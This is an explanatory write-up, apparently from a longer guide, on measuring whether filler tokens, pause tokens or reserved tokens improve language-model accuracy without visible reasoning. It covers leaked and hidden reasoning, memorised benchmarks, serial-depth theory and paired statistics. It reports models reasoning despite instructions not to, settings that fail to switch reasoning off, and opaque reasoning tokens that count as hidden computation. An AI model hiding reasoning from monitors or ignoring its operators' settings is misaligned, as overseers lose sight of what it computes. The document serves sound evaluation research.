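A model may also resume thinking after an empty thinking block. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes research that found three kinds of response when a model was supposed to skip its thinking. Some models answered directly, some resumed thinking and then wrote a second closing marker, and others resumed thinking without any marker. A script can find the second kind by counting closing markers, but the third looks like an ordinary reply, so the tester has to check its length or read it.

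### Leaked reasoning and the problems that remain

Models can also write out reasoning when the prompt forbids it. Baherwani and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 nested arithmetic problems of five to seven operations and asked them to count before answering. Opus 4.5 wrote out real reasoning in about 60% of its responses and Opus 4.6 in about 90%.

Discarding those responses creates a selection effect, because models tend to break the rule on harder problems and the responses that remain come from easier ones. In the run where 61.1% of Opus 4.5's responses contained reasoning, its accuracy on the rest was 67.4%. In two other configurations, fewer than 1% of responses contained reasoning, and accuracy was 57.0% and 58.3%. Discarding responses appears to have inflated accuracy by about ten points, nearly as much as the filler gain the paper reports for this model on the same task.

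Prefilling solved the problem for Opus 4.5. It was not available for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, and Baherwani and colleagues mark those results with a warning. How bad the problem is for each model can be estimated from the margins of error. For an accuracy *p* with standard error *s*, the number of responses behind it is roughly

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{s^2}$$

The printed margins seem to be one standard error, because Opus 4.5's baseline of 45.8% ± 1.6 would then imply about 970 responses, close to the 1,000 problems in the test. On the same assumption, Opus 4.6's baseline of 61.7% ± 2.4 implies about 410 responses, and its filler result of 91.7% ± 3.1 implies about 80. The apparent 30-point gain therefore compares two very different sets of problems, so it would be a mistake to read it as an effect of filler.

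A tester who can't prefill could limit the comparison of the two runs to problems where neither response contains reasoning. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result applies only to the easier problems that remain.

Another approach is to keep the leaked responses and mark them wrong. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) compares models' no-reasoning scores with how well their underlying base models predict text. Some of the models keep reasoning when told not to. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, the post excludes any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of samples and, for the remaining Claude models, counts each sample with reasoning as wrong.

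To illustrate the effect of the choice of rule, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and reasons on 100 of them despite being told not to. It gets 90 of those 100 right, and 450 of the other 900.

| Treatment of the 100 leaked responses | Score |
|---|---|
| Mark them like the others | 54% |
| Discard them | 50% |
| Count them as wrong | 45% |

Without reasoning, the model would have got between none and all of those 100 questions right, so its true baseline is between 45% and 55%. If most of them were hard, the baseline is near the bottom of that range. Counting them all as wrong can only make the score too low, and the 10% cut-off keeps the error below about 10 points.

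That is acceptable for a comparison across many models whose scores differ widely. It is too loose for a test of filler tokens, where the effect may be only 6 points and the filler prompt may itself cause more leaks than the baseline prompt. In such a test, the leak rate should be around 1% or less in both runs, and the tester should publish both rates. Excluding models can also skew the comparison, because it removes the ones that reason most persistently, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

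### Models that keep reasoning

The website *Make No Mistakes* sent the same short requests for small programs to recent GPT and Claude models at every available effort level. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow reasoning to be turned off, so their runs start at "low". Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted the "off" setting, but on two of the six tasks it still used its entire allowance of 128,000 output tokens on hidden reasoning. According to the site, "off" for Sonnet means reasoning only between tool calls, and these tasks had no tools. The site ran each task only once, so its results don't show how often this happens, but they do show that the setting doesn't guarantee that reasoning is off.

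Testers cannot get a true no-reasoning baseline for a model like Opus 5.5. The score at low effort is a different measurement and should have a different name, even if many of the responses contain few or no reasoning tokens. Keeping only the responses with no reasoning tokens would bring back the selection effect, since models tend to skip reasoning on questions they find easy.

### What would confirm GPT-5.5's 99.8%

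Baherwani and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 through OpenRouter with reasoning disabled and could not prefill its answers. Its baseline on nested arithmetic was 99.8%, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.2 and 51.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. These problems have up to seven operations, including integer division and remainders, and many of the operations depend on earlier results. On four-digit multiplication, GPT-5.5 scored 98.5% and GPT-5.2 scored 33.2%.

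Visible leaks are unlikely to explain the score. The margin of 0.1 points is about what the formula above gives for 1,000 responses, so the researchers probably discarded few of them. The two main remaining explanations are that GPT-5.5 can do this arithmetic within its forward passes, or that it used hidden reasoning despite the setting. The first is possible, since Wang, Low and colleagues found that better base models are better at answering without reasoning. But a rise from 23% to nearly 100% within one model family is large enough to need checking.

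The first check is that every response has a reasoning-token count of zero. An average can hide a few long responses, and a missing count doesn't mean zero. GPT-5's counts seemed to come in steps of 64, so a little reasoning might be reported as zero. The total output should therefore also be only slightly longer than the numeric answer.

Setting a very low output limit is a second way to check that reasoning is off, and it doesn't depend on the reported reasoning count. With a limit of about 20 tokens, a model that answers immediately can finish, but one that reasons first will mostly return nothing, as GPT-5 did at a limit of 63 tokens. The tester should also send the questions directly to OpenAI, because intermediaries sometimes fail to pass on a setting, as Epoch AI found with gpt-oss.

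The most informative test is to make the problems longer, because a single forward pass can do only a limited number of dependent steps. Baherwani and colleagues chose four-digit multiplication because frontier models could not solve five-digit problems without a chain of thought. If GPT-5.5 is answering without reasoning, its accuracy should fall steeply at some point, perhaps with six-digit numbers or 20 nested operations. If it still gets nearly everything right with 40 operations, it is almost certainly reasoning somewhere or using a calculator. A fall in accuracy would be weaker evidence that reasoning is off, because a model doing a small amount of hidden reasoning would also fail eventually. Running the same problems at low reasoning effort would show how much accuracy differs between the two settings as the problems get longer.

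Even if the baseline passes these checks, the arithmetic problems are no use for testing filler with GPT-5.5, because its score can rise by only 0.2 points. Longer problems would help here too.

### Memorised problems

A model can also answer immediately because it has memorized the answer. It then needs no reasoning, visible or hidden, so its baseline measures recall. Filler would add little on such a problem, so a contaminated benchmark can hide a real effect of filler.

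Greenblatt encountered this problem when choosing questions for the filler tests. Claude Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of older problems from the AIME, the AMC and the widely used MATH collection right without reasoning. The stronger evidence of recall was that its accuracy was unrelated to the problems' difficulty, since a model that works out its answers should fail more often on harder problems. Greenblatt therefore rejected all three sources.

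The replacement set has 907 mostly easy problems. About 600 are from MATHCOUNTS, an American competition for middle-school students, and about 250 are from Hungarian competitions for high-school students. Around 40 come from a competition held after the model's training data ended. Most of the sources don't print the answer right next to the problem, so a model that has read them is less likely to have learned the two together. On this set, accuracy fell smoothly as estimated difficulty and solving time rose. With each problem repeated five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those that would take a strong high-school student three to four minutes. Its baseline accuracy on the whole set was 45%, far below its score on the AIME, a much harder exam.

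The check is more reliable for detecting a bad benchmark than for confirming a good one. Opus 4.5 itself rated the difficulty of the problems, and it may have rated familiar ones as easier. In that case, accuracy would fall with rated difficulty even if the model had memorised part of the set. Greenblatt still considers it plausible that contamination affects the results. Hidden reasoning could also flatten the curve, by raising accuracy on hard problems. The prefilled "Answer:" makes that unlikely for Opus 4.5, but for a model without prefilling, the tester would have to rule it out before attributing a flat curve to memorisation.

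Randomly generated arithmetic almost entirely avoids the problem of memorised answers, because the model is very unlikely to have seen the expression before. But it tests only a narrow skill. For competition problems, a tester can change the numbers and work out the new answers. A model that has memorised the original will tend to give the old answer, which is now wrong.

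## Which tasks filler tokens could help with

A clean baseline shows how much room there is for improvement, but on many tasks filler tokens couldn't improve the score. A tester can often predict this by splitting the solution into steps and noting which ones need the result of an earlier step. Filler could help when many steps can be done in parallel, but it should do almost nothing for a long chain in which each step depends on the previous one.

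### Width and depth

*Think Before You Speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes the difference between filler tokens and reasoning tokens with two measures. Computational depth is the number of operations that run in sequence, and computational width is the number that run in parallel in each layer. In a model with *L* layers, adding *n* filler tokens to a prompt of *K* tokens increases the width from *K* to *K* + *n* but leaves the depth at *L*. If the model writes *m* reasoning tokens instead, it feeds each one back into the first layer, so the depth can grow to about *m* × *L*.

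For a model with 60 layers and 100 extra tokens, this gives:

| | 100 filler tokens in the prompt | 100 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Extra layer computations (one layer at one position) | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Longest chain of layers before the answer | 60 | about 6,000 |
| Forward passes, including the one for the answer | 1 | 101 |

Filler tokens add as much computation as reasoning tokens, but they add it in parallel, while reasoning tokens can add it in sequence. The 6,000 is a maximum that a chain reaches only if every token passes on something the next step needs, and much ordinary reasoning consists of words like "the".

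The 60 is not quite exact either, because attention adds up values from every position, and longer sums take slightly longer. If a circuit adds numbers two at a time, it needs 7 rounds for 100 numbers and 8 for 200. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, work this out for Google's Gemma 3 models by counting single operations, such as one addition, instead of layers. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, they find that the longest chain in one forward pass over *T* tokens is at most

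$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

operations. Going from 100 tokens to 200 adds just 20 operations to about 11,455, or less than 0.2%.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximation for any standard transformer, where *d* is the length of the model's vectors and *S* is the number of tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

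In a model with 60 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, adding 100 filler tokens to a 100-token prompt lengthens the longest chain of operations from 4,560 to 4,620. With 100 reasoning tokens instead, the chain could reach about 465,000 operations.

### A task that splits and one that doesn't

Suppose a prompt lists 100 four-digit numbers and then asks how many of them are divisible by 37. Each number can be checked independently. With 100 filler tokens after the question, the model could check one number at each filler position, then only have to count the divisible ones at the answer position.

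Filler tokens are less useful when the prompt puts the question before the numbers, because the model can then check each number at that number's own position. If the question comes after the numbers, the model processes them without access to the question, and the filler positions are the first with access to both.

Suppose the task is to start with 7 and repeat the following 50 times: square the number, add 1 and keep the last four digits. The first three results are 50, 2501 and 5002. The model can't compute the third result without the second. If each round took three layers, a 60-layer model would complete 20 rounds in one forward pass, with or without filler. If it could write each result in two tokens, 100 reasoning tokens would be enough for all 50 rounds.

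Some tasks that look sequential can be done largely in parallel. For example, if a ball is under one of five cups and the cups are swapped 64 times, following the ball takes 64 steps. But a solver can also merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on, which takes only six rounds. Filler positions could hold the partial results. The limit therefore depends on the longest chain of steps in the best available method, which may be much shorter than the chain in the obvious method. A given model may not have learned the better method.

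Filler can help with a short chain of dependent calculations. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 equations in which each value depended on the previous one, and filler nearly doubled the model's accuracy. Those problems need only a few calculations, which can fit within the model's layers, and the extra positions may make each calculation more reliable. The argument about depth rules out a benefit only when the chain is too long for the layers.

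### What the padding theorems prove

Complexity theory makes the same distinction with circuits, which are networks of simple gates arranged in layers. TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as *n*² or *n*³. Each gate computes AND, OR or NOT, or checks whether more than a certain number of its inputs are on.

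Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, is in TC0. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network is probably outside TC0, and so is combining a long list of rearrangements, as in the cup task. Both exclusions depend on conjectures that most researchers accept but nobody has proved. A smaller class, AC0, is defined the same way but without the vote-counting gates, and it does not contain parity.

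Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every problem in TC0 in one forward pass if it is given a polynomial number of filler tokens. Researchers already knew that such a transformer cannot solve anything outside TC0 in one forward pass, even with that much filler.

The proof rewrites a problem as a logical formula, such as "there are positions *x*, *y* and *z* whose numbers add up to zero". With *k* variables and *n* positions, there are *n*<sup>*k*</sup> ways to fill in the variables, and the construction assigns one padding token to each. Each layer then evaluates one more level of the formula for all of these cases at once. Three variables and 100 positions would require a million padding tokens, so the construction is not practical.

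Merrill and Sabharwal assume a slightly idealised transformer. Each attention head attends only to the position with the highest score, or averages over the positions that tie for it. A layer can pick out parts of a vector before normalising it, and the number of bits of precision grows logarithmically with the input length.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, reached a similar result by building the circuit directly. In their construction, each pause token represents a gate or a connection between gates, and two transformer layers compute one circuit layer. The position vectors also store the circuit's wiring. Their length grows with the logarithm of the input length, and numbers too large to represent are capped at the maximum value.

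The result depends on the precision:

| Precision | With polynomially many pause tokens | Do pause tokens provably add anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Exactly AC0 | Yes |
| Growing with the logarithm of the input length | Exactly TC0 | Not known |

The "yes" in the first row applies when the designer can build a separate model for each input length. If one simple procedure has to generate all the models, London and Kanade's proof compares models with the same number of layers and needs more than polynomially many pause tokens. A proof for the second row would require a better understanding of what TC0 circuits of limited size cannot do, which is a long-standing open problem. So the "strictly increase" in the paper's title has been proved only for fixed precision.

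London and Kanade also prove that, at fixed precision, pause tokens cannot fully replace extra layers. For any number of layers, some deeper model can solve problems that the shallower one cannot, even with polynomially many pause tokens.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that these equivalences don't depend much on the idealisations. They hold for the softmax attention that real models use, and widening the vectors beyond a certain minimum makes no difference. The precision and the number of layers are what matter. The paper also explains why padding is so useful in the proofs. An attention layer compares every position with every other, so its work is proportional to the square of the length. A task with a cubic number of combinations to check can exceed that, and extra positions make up the difference.

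These theorems are a limited guide to choosing a benchmark because they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, whereas a benchmark question has a fixed length. A 60-layer model may well find a path through a network of ten points in one forward pass, even though the general problem is probably outside TC0. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would produce them. They give much stronger support to the negative prediction about long sequential chains than to any positive prediction about a particular model.

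### Teaching small models to use dots

In 2024, Pfau and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to use filler tokens. Their main task was 3SUM, in which the model must decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a short string of digits. Addition works on each digit position separately and keeps only the last digit of each sum, so 7 + 3 gives 0.

One of their examples has four items: A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. There are six pairs, so six dots could each take one:

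| Dot | Pair | Sum | Third item needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | 11 | 99 | No |
| 2 | A + C | 74 | 36 | No |
| 3 | A + D | 28 | 82 | No |
| 4 | B + C | 83 | 27 | Yes, D |
| 5 | B + D | 37 | 73 | Yes, C |
| 6 | C + D | 90 | 10 | Yes, B |

Each dot can add up its pair in one layer and look for the missing item in the next. The answer position then checks whether any dot has found a match. Here the answer is yes, since B, C and D add up to zero. A longer list needs more dots (12 items make 66 pairs), but the procedure still has three stages.

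The researchers trained a four-layer Llama model with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples. On lists of 12 three-digit items, it reached 100% accuracy with filler and 66% without, which the paper describes as near random. The version without filler had five times as many passes over the training data, so too little training is unlikely to explain its lower accuracy. With only six items, the model could learn the task without filler, so filler helped only when the task required more than the model could do at its existing positions.

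The model had difficulty learning to use the dots. In the successful runs, it trained on an even mix of filler examples and written chains of thought that listed the pair sums in a fixed order. These chains showed the model a useful calculation for every position. When Pfau and colleagues trained the model on filler examples alone, accuracy on 14-item lists stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. They also tried step-by-step chains of thought that checked the second digits of three items only if the first digits added up to zero. The model didn't learn to use filler from these chains in eight of nine runs.

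The second task was a variant of 2SUM, in which the model counts the pairs that add up to zero. A random shift disguises the digits, and the prompt reveals which shift only at the end, so the model can't start on the sums while it reads the list. These are the best results from five runs:

| Output before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.1% |
| Filler | 93.6% |
| Nothing | 78.7% |

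Always giving the most common answer would score 63%, and the models reached 75% almost immediately, so the version without filler learned little beyond the statistics of the answers. The filler in this task included a copy of the disguised list, with dots in between, so it is closer to problem repeats than to pure filler by the definitions used here.

London and Kanade saw a similar need for guidance when they trained two-layer models on parity. No version did better than chance without intermediate targets. When trained with these targets, a model without pause tokens fell to chance by the time strings reached 100 bits, while pause tokens kept accuracy high on much longer strings. Letting tokens draw on later text did not help as much as adding pause tokens.

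All these models were tiny and trained for a single task. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, and they expected integer addition to be too simple to show a benefit in large models. These predictions have not held up well, since DeepSeek V3 and Claude Opus 4.5 have both done better on arithmetic with filler, without any known training of this kind.

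### Pause tokens in pretraining

Goyal and colleagues had tried a more general approach in 2023. They pretrained a billion-parameter model on ordinary text with a new pause token inserted at random places, making up about 10% of each sequence. They then fine-tuned the model on nine separate tasks, with 10 or 50 pauses between each question and its answer. For comparison, they also took a normally pretrained model and introduced the pauses only at fine-tuning.

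The table shows the better of the results from the two pause counts, which slightly favours the pause columns. Depending on the test, the scores measure accuracy, exact matches or overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | No pauses | Pauses at fine-tuning only | Pauses from pretraining on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 34.8 |
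| Natural Questions (facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| Web Questions (facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 16.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| PhysicalIQA | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

The model improved on eight of the nine tasks when it was trained with pause tokens from pretraining onward. When the tokens were introduced only at fine-tuning, most changes were small and two scores fell. Using full stops instead of pause tokens did not help the normally trained model.

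The largest gain was on SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a passage. That fits the argument about width, because a model can search many parts of a passage at once. The gain on GSM8K, where solutions take several dependent steps, was one point, about the same as the variation between runs. But a smaller model, with 130 million parameters, gained nothing on SQuAD, although it improved on six other tasks. Goyal and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity for many different computations at the extra positions.

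When the researchers tested a model that had learned to use pauses but removed the pauses, its performance fell sharply. Comparing its scores with and without pauses therefore exaggerates their benefit, because part of the gap comes from removing something the model was trained to use. The fair comparison is with a similar model trained without pauses, as in the table.

### Tokens that the model chooses

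A fixed dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it cannot carry information about an intermediate result from one forward pass to the next. If the model can choose between different tokens, its choice can depend on an intermediate result, and the next forward pass receives the chosen token at its first layer.

In the cafeteria problem, a model could learn to write an otherwise meaningless token, say "C", whenever an intermediate result is 3. After subtracting 20 from 23, it would write C, then add 6 in the next pass. The model could use C just as it would use a written "3", though a reader would learn no more from it than from a dot.

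The capacity of such tokens is easy to calculate. A choice among 64 tokens carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 64 = 6 bits, so 128 of them carry at most 768 bits. An ordinary token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 carries up to 17 bits, and a fixed dot carries none. (If the model can choose how many dots to write, the number of dots can carry a little information, so a tester should fix that number.)

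Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, trained models to reason in this way, with a method they call Abstract Chain-of-Thought. They added 64 reserved tokens to the vocabulary, which had no meaning at the start. The model writes up to 128 of them before its reply. The training has two stages:

1. **Warm-up.** The model first sees a question, a written chain of thought, a row of reserved tokens and the answer. The reserved tokens can draw on the written reasoning, but the answer can't, so anything useful in the reasoning has to reach it through the reserved positions. Next, the researchers remove the written reasoning. The model produces reserved tokens from the question alone, and they train it on these together with the correct answer. They repeat both phases three times. In the first round the reserved tokens are random, and after that the model chooses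 them.

2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model's reasoning is restricted to the reserved tokens, and another model, gpt-oss-20b, scores its attempts at each question.

Here are the results for Qwen3-8B. The token counts include the reasoning and the reply. The second column shows the same model after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with ordinary written reasoning.

| Test | Written reasoning: score / tokens | Abstract Chain-of-Thought: score / tokens |
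|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6 / 1,671 | 90.8 / 144 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several texts) | 58.1 / 735 | 58.8 / 171 |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 58.4 / 496 | 60.8 / 225 |
| GPQA Diamond | 51.5 / 1,382 | 50.5 / 174 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6 / 9,343 | 24.4 / 3,438 |

On MATH-500, the model used 11.6 times fewer tokens and lost 1.8 points. Both parts of the training were necessary. On the same test, warm-up alone reached 88.0% and reinforcement learning alone reached 82.0%, slightly below the original model's 82.4%.

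The AIME result is less impressive than it looks. At most 128 of the 3,438 tokens can be reserved tokens, so the model presumably still reasoned in words, but in the reply, which averaged more than 3,300 tokens. The scores are also consistent with a total of 90 attempts, in which case the original model's 23.3% and the other two scores, 24.4% and 25.6%, are each one correct answer apart. Ramji and colleagues also ran the Qwen3 models without their built-in thinking mode, so the written-reasoning column doesn't show the best these models can do.

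To test whether the particular tokens matter, the researchers shuffled the reserved tokens before the model replied, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 7.8 points. The order of these tokens therefore affects the reply, whereas shuffling a row of identical dots would change nothing. Some of the loss may have occurred because the shuffled sequences were unfamiliar to the model, rather than because information was lost.

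The paper also tested fixed pause tokens. On MATH-500 they reached 78.6% with 142 tokens, 12 points below Abstract Chain-of-Thought at almost the same length. The original model also scored higher, but it had far more room to reason, writing 1,205 tokens per problem. The 12-point gap doesn't measure only the value of letting the model choose its tokens, because only the reserved tokens received the two-stage training. The cleanest control would use that training with a single reserved token, so the model could choose only the length. Ramji and colleagues varied the number of reserved tokens from 1 to 512 and report that the overall trends persisted. If that includes the case with one token, the training must account for part of the gain.

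A tester should therefore not classify reserved tokens as filler, even though they look just as empty. Like written reasoning tokens, they take one forward pass each and can extend the chain of dependent steps. Sheffield and colleagues count them as hidden computation, unlike ordinary written reasoning, because their meanings don't come from pretraining on text that people can understand. By their method, 128 reserved tokens in a 60-layer model allow a hidden chain of more than 7,000 layers, compared with 60 for any number of dots.

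### Making a prediction for a benchmark

For a model that has to answer at once, a tester can take a few typical questions and write down the longest chain of dependent steps and the number of parts that could run side by side. These are some examples for a 60-layer model:

| Task | Longest chain | Parallel parts | Could filler help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM with 12 items | Three stages | 66 pairs | Yes |
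| Divisibility of 100 numbers, question last | One check, then a count | 100 | Yes |
| The same, question first | One check, then a count | 100 | Less, since the numbers' own positions can do the checks |
| Adding two recalled facts | Two lookups at once, then a sum | 2 | A little |
| Four equations, each using the last | Four calculations | 1 | Possibly, since the chain fits within the layers |
| 50 rounds of squaring | 50 rounds | 1 | No, if a round takes more than one or two layers |

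Even when the answer is "yes", filler can help only if the model has learned to use the filler positions. On additions of two facts, for example, Brauer and colleagues found that 50 counting tokens raised the accuracy of the open-weight model Kimi K2 from 27.3% to 35.6%, while 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's only from 21.1% to 24.1%. The model's accuracy without filler matters too. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-397B in a setting where it got every multiplication wrong without filler, and it also got every one wrong with filler.

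The "no" in the last row makes that task a useful control. If filler substantially raises accuracy on 50 rounds of squaring, the tester should check for reasoning that has leaked into the output, a hidden thinking block or a shortcut in the problems before attributing the gain to the filler.

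## Testing whether filler tokens change accuracy

To find out whether a model benefits from filler tokens, a tester has to run the same problems with and without them and compare accuracy. Analyzing how a task splits into steps shows only that filler could help. The effect is often a few percentage points, so small changes to the prompt or the statistical analysis can change the conclusion.

### Setting up the runs

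The tester first fixes a set of problems, which every run uses in full, and then takes the no-reasoning baseline. The filler run should differ from the baseline in one respect only, the text between the question and the answer. With counting as the filler, the end of the prompt could look like this:

```
Problem: What is (46 - 12) * 3?
Filler: 1 2 3 4 5 ... 100
Answer:
```

The prompt has to end with the word "Answer:", after any filler tokens. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested filler before and after "Answer:" and found that accuracy fell sharply when the filler came after. A model that has just read a long row of dots tends to continue with another dot. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports zero accuracy when tokens were placed at the very end of the input, because the model repeated them.

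*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* reports a gain only when the meaningless tokens stood between the system prompt and the question, where the computation at those tokens cannot use the question. Baherwani and colleagues found no clear effect in that position on Claude Opus 4.5, which gained 1.6 points on multiplication and lost 1.6 on nested arithmetic. The two papers probably used different kinds of test, because the model in the first scored 72.4% on MATH-500 and 23.1% on the 2024 AIME without the extra tokens, which suggests that it was writing out its solutions.

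The worked examples in the prompt need to contain the same filler as the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication with 17 kinds of filler, including Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi and names of animals, each about 100 tokens long. The effect varied much more between kinds of filler without worked examples (a standard deviation of 5.2 points) than with ten examples containing the filler (1.2 points). The kinds that did the most harm without examples also gave the best results with five or ten. A filler chosen by testing without examples may therefore be one of the worst once examples are added.

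These are the runs for a full test:

| Run | Text between the question and "Answer:" | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, twice | None | Shows how much the score varies between identical runs |
| Counting | 1 to 100 | Measures the effect of filler |
| Dots or stock text | The same number of tokens | Shows whether the kind of filler matters |
| Other lengths | Counting to 30, 300 and 1,000 | Finds the best length and the point where filler does harm |
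| Announcement only | None, although the instructions mention filler | Measures the effect of the wording |
| Filler first | None, because the filler comes before the question | Detects effects that do not depend on the question |
| Problem repeats | One to nine more copies of the problem | Compares filler with rereading |

Fillers need to be compared at equal token counts because one number or word can take several tokens. Counting from 1 to 100 takes about 200 tokens in the models that Baherwani and colleagues tested, so 100 dots would not match it in length.

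Running the baseline a second time takes little extra compute and shows how much the score varies without any change to the prompt. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports Gemini 3 Pro's baseline on the competition problems as 47.1% in one table and 46.1% in another, so a one-point difference is not evidence that filler tokens changed this model's accuracy.

The announcement-only run deals with the objection that a model might just try harder when the prompt mentions extra space to process the problem. A reader raised this with Greenblatt, who then ran the control on Claude Opus 4.5. With 300 numbers and the usual explanation, it scored 51.1%. It scored 50.4% with the numbers but no explanation, and 51.1% when the prompt called them "distractor tokens". When the prompt announced filler and then left it out, the score was 45.8%, about the same as the 45.2% baseline.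 So the tokens made the difference and the wording did not. (Another reader objected to lying to the model. A tester can avoid this by saying that filler will follow with a certain probability.)

The model can also write the filler itself. Opus 4.5 scored 82.0% on multiplication this way and 80.7% when the researchers supplied the filler, a difference within the margin of error. But a model may not follow the instructions, a problem that supplying the filler avoids. Brauer and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 produced the requested filler in only 71% of attempts, so its scores cover just those attempts.

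### Comparing the answers problem by problem

Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 45.2% to 51.0% on 907 competition problems illustrates why the comparison should be paired, using the same problems in both runs. If the two runs had used different problems, the standard error of the difference would have been 2.3 points. The 5.8-point gain would then be 2.5 standard errors, which would happen by chance about once in 80 tests.

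The runs used the same problems, however, and most of those were either too hard for the model both times or easy enough both times. Greenblatt's paired t-test gave a *p*-value of 4 in 10 million. Working backwards from that value and the two scores, and assuming one answer per problem in each run, gives roughly these counts:

| | Right with filler | Wrong with filler |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without filler** | 381 | 29 |
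| **Wrong without filler** | 82 | 415 |

Only the 111 problems whose result flipped carry information about the filler. If filler had no effect, a flip would be equally likely in either direction, and about 55 problems would improve, with a standard deviation of 5.3. In fact 82 did. McNemar's test puts this in one number, where *b* is the number of problems that improved and *c* the number that got worse:

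$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{82 - 29}{\sqrt{111}} \approx 5.0$$

The share of problems that flip also determines how many problems a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of δ at the usual 5% level, when a share *d* of the problems flip, the number is about

$$n \approx \frac{8d}{\delta^2}$$

When 12% of problems switch between right and wrong, as here, a paired comparison needs about 270 problems to detect a gain of 6 points and about 1,070 to detect a gain of 3. An unpaired comparison of scores near 50% would need about 1,100 problems per run for the 6-point gain and 4,400 for the 3-point gain. An AIME paper has only 30 problems, far too few for either kind of comparison.

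A report of a result has to include both the answers that filler corrected and the answers it made wrong. Brauer and colleagues write that when DeepSeek V3 added two recalled facts, counting filler changed its answer from wrong to right on 135 of the 1,500 problems, or 9%. Their McNemar *p*-value of about 0.0005 implies that roughly 83 other answers went from right to wrong, so the net gain is about 3.5 percentage points.

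Testing many models also produces some false positives. Greenblatt's comparison of a wide range of models contains 72 tests, of which three or four would fall below *p* = 0.05 even if filler and repeats had no effect. GPT-5.2's small gain from filler on competition problems (*p* = 0.049) and GPT-5.1's small loss from repeats on arithmetic (*p* = 0.042) could easily be false positives. Chance could not explain the main results for Claude and Gemini, since many of their *p*-values are below one in a million.

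### No gain in 2023, clear gains in 2025

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant with rows of dots. The rows ranged in length from zero to the length of the longest reasoning the model had written for that question. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight multiple-choice tests, and it fell slightly on some, such as TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA.

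On seven of those tests, though, written reasoning changed accuracy by less than 5 points, so little gain could be expected from filler. The exception was AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, so the failure of the dots there is informative. This failure and the dot control that Wei and colleagues had run on Google's models led many researchers to conclude that a model needs special training to use filler.

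Greenblatt's tests in December 2025 overturned that. They used the 907 competition problems and generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. The filler was a count to 100 for the arithmetic and to 300 for the competition problems. In the runs with repeats, the prompt contained each arithmetic problem ten times or each competition problem five times.

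| Model | Arithmetic: baseline / filler / repeats | Competition problems: baseline / filler / repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% / 58.7% / 59.8% | 45.2% / 51.0% / 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% / 56.8% / 60.3% | 39.4% / 46.1% / 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% / 31.8% / 68.3% | 47.1% / 53.3% / 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% / 26.2% / 33.3% | 27.0% / 29.1% / 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% / 14.3% / 14.2% | 20.2% / 20.8% / 22.4% |
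| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% / 18.0% / 17.2% | 28.2% / 30.4% / 29.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2% / 15.0% / 15.5% | 31.6% / 32.7% / 35.8% |

Filler did not improve GPT-4.1's accuracy on either set. Repeats clearly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, but filler hardly did. Greenblatt chose the lengths based on more extensive runs on Claude models, which may put other models at a disadvantage.

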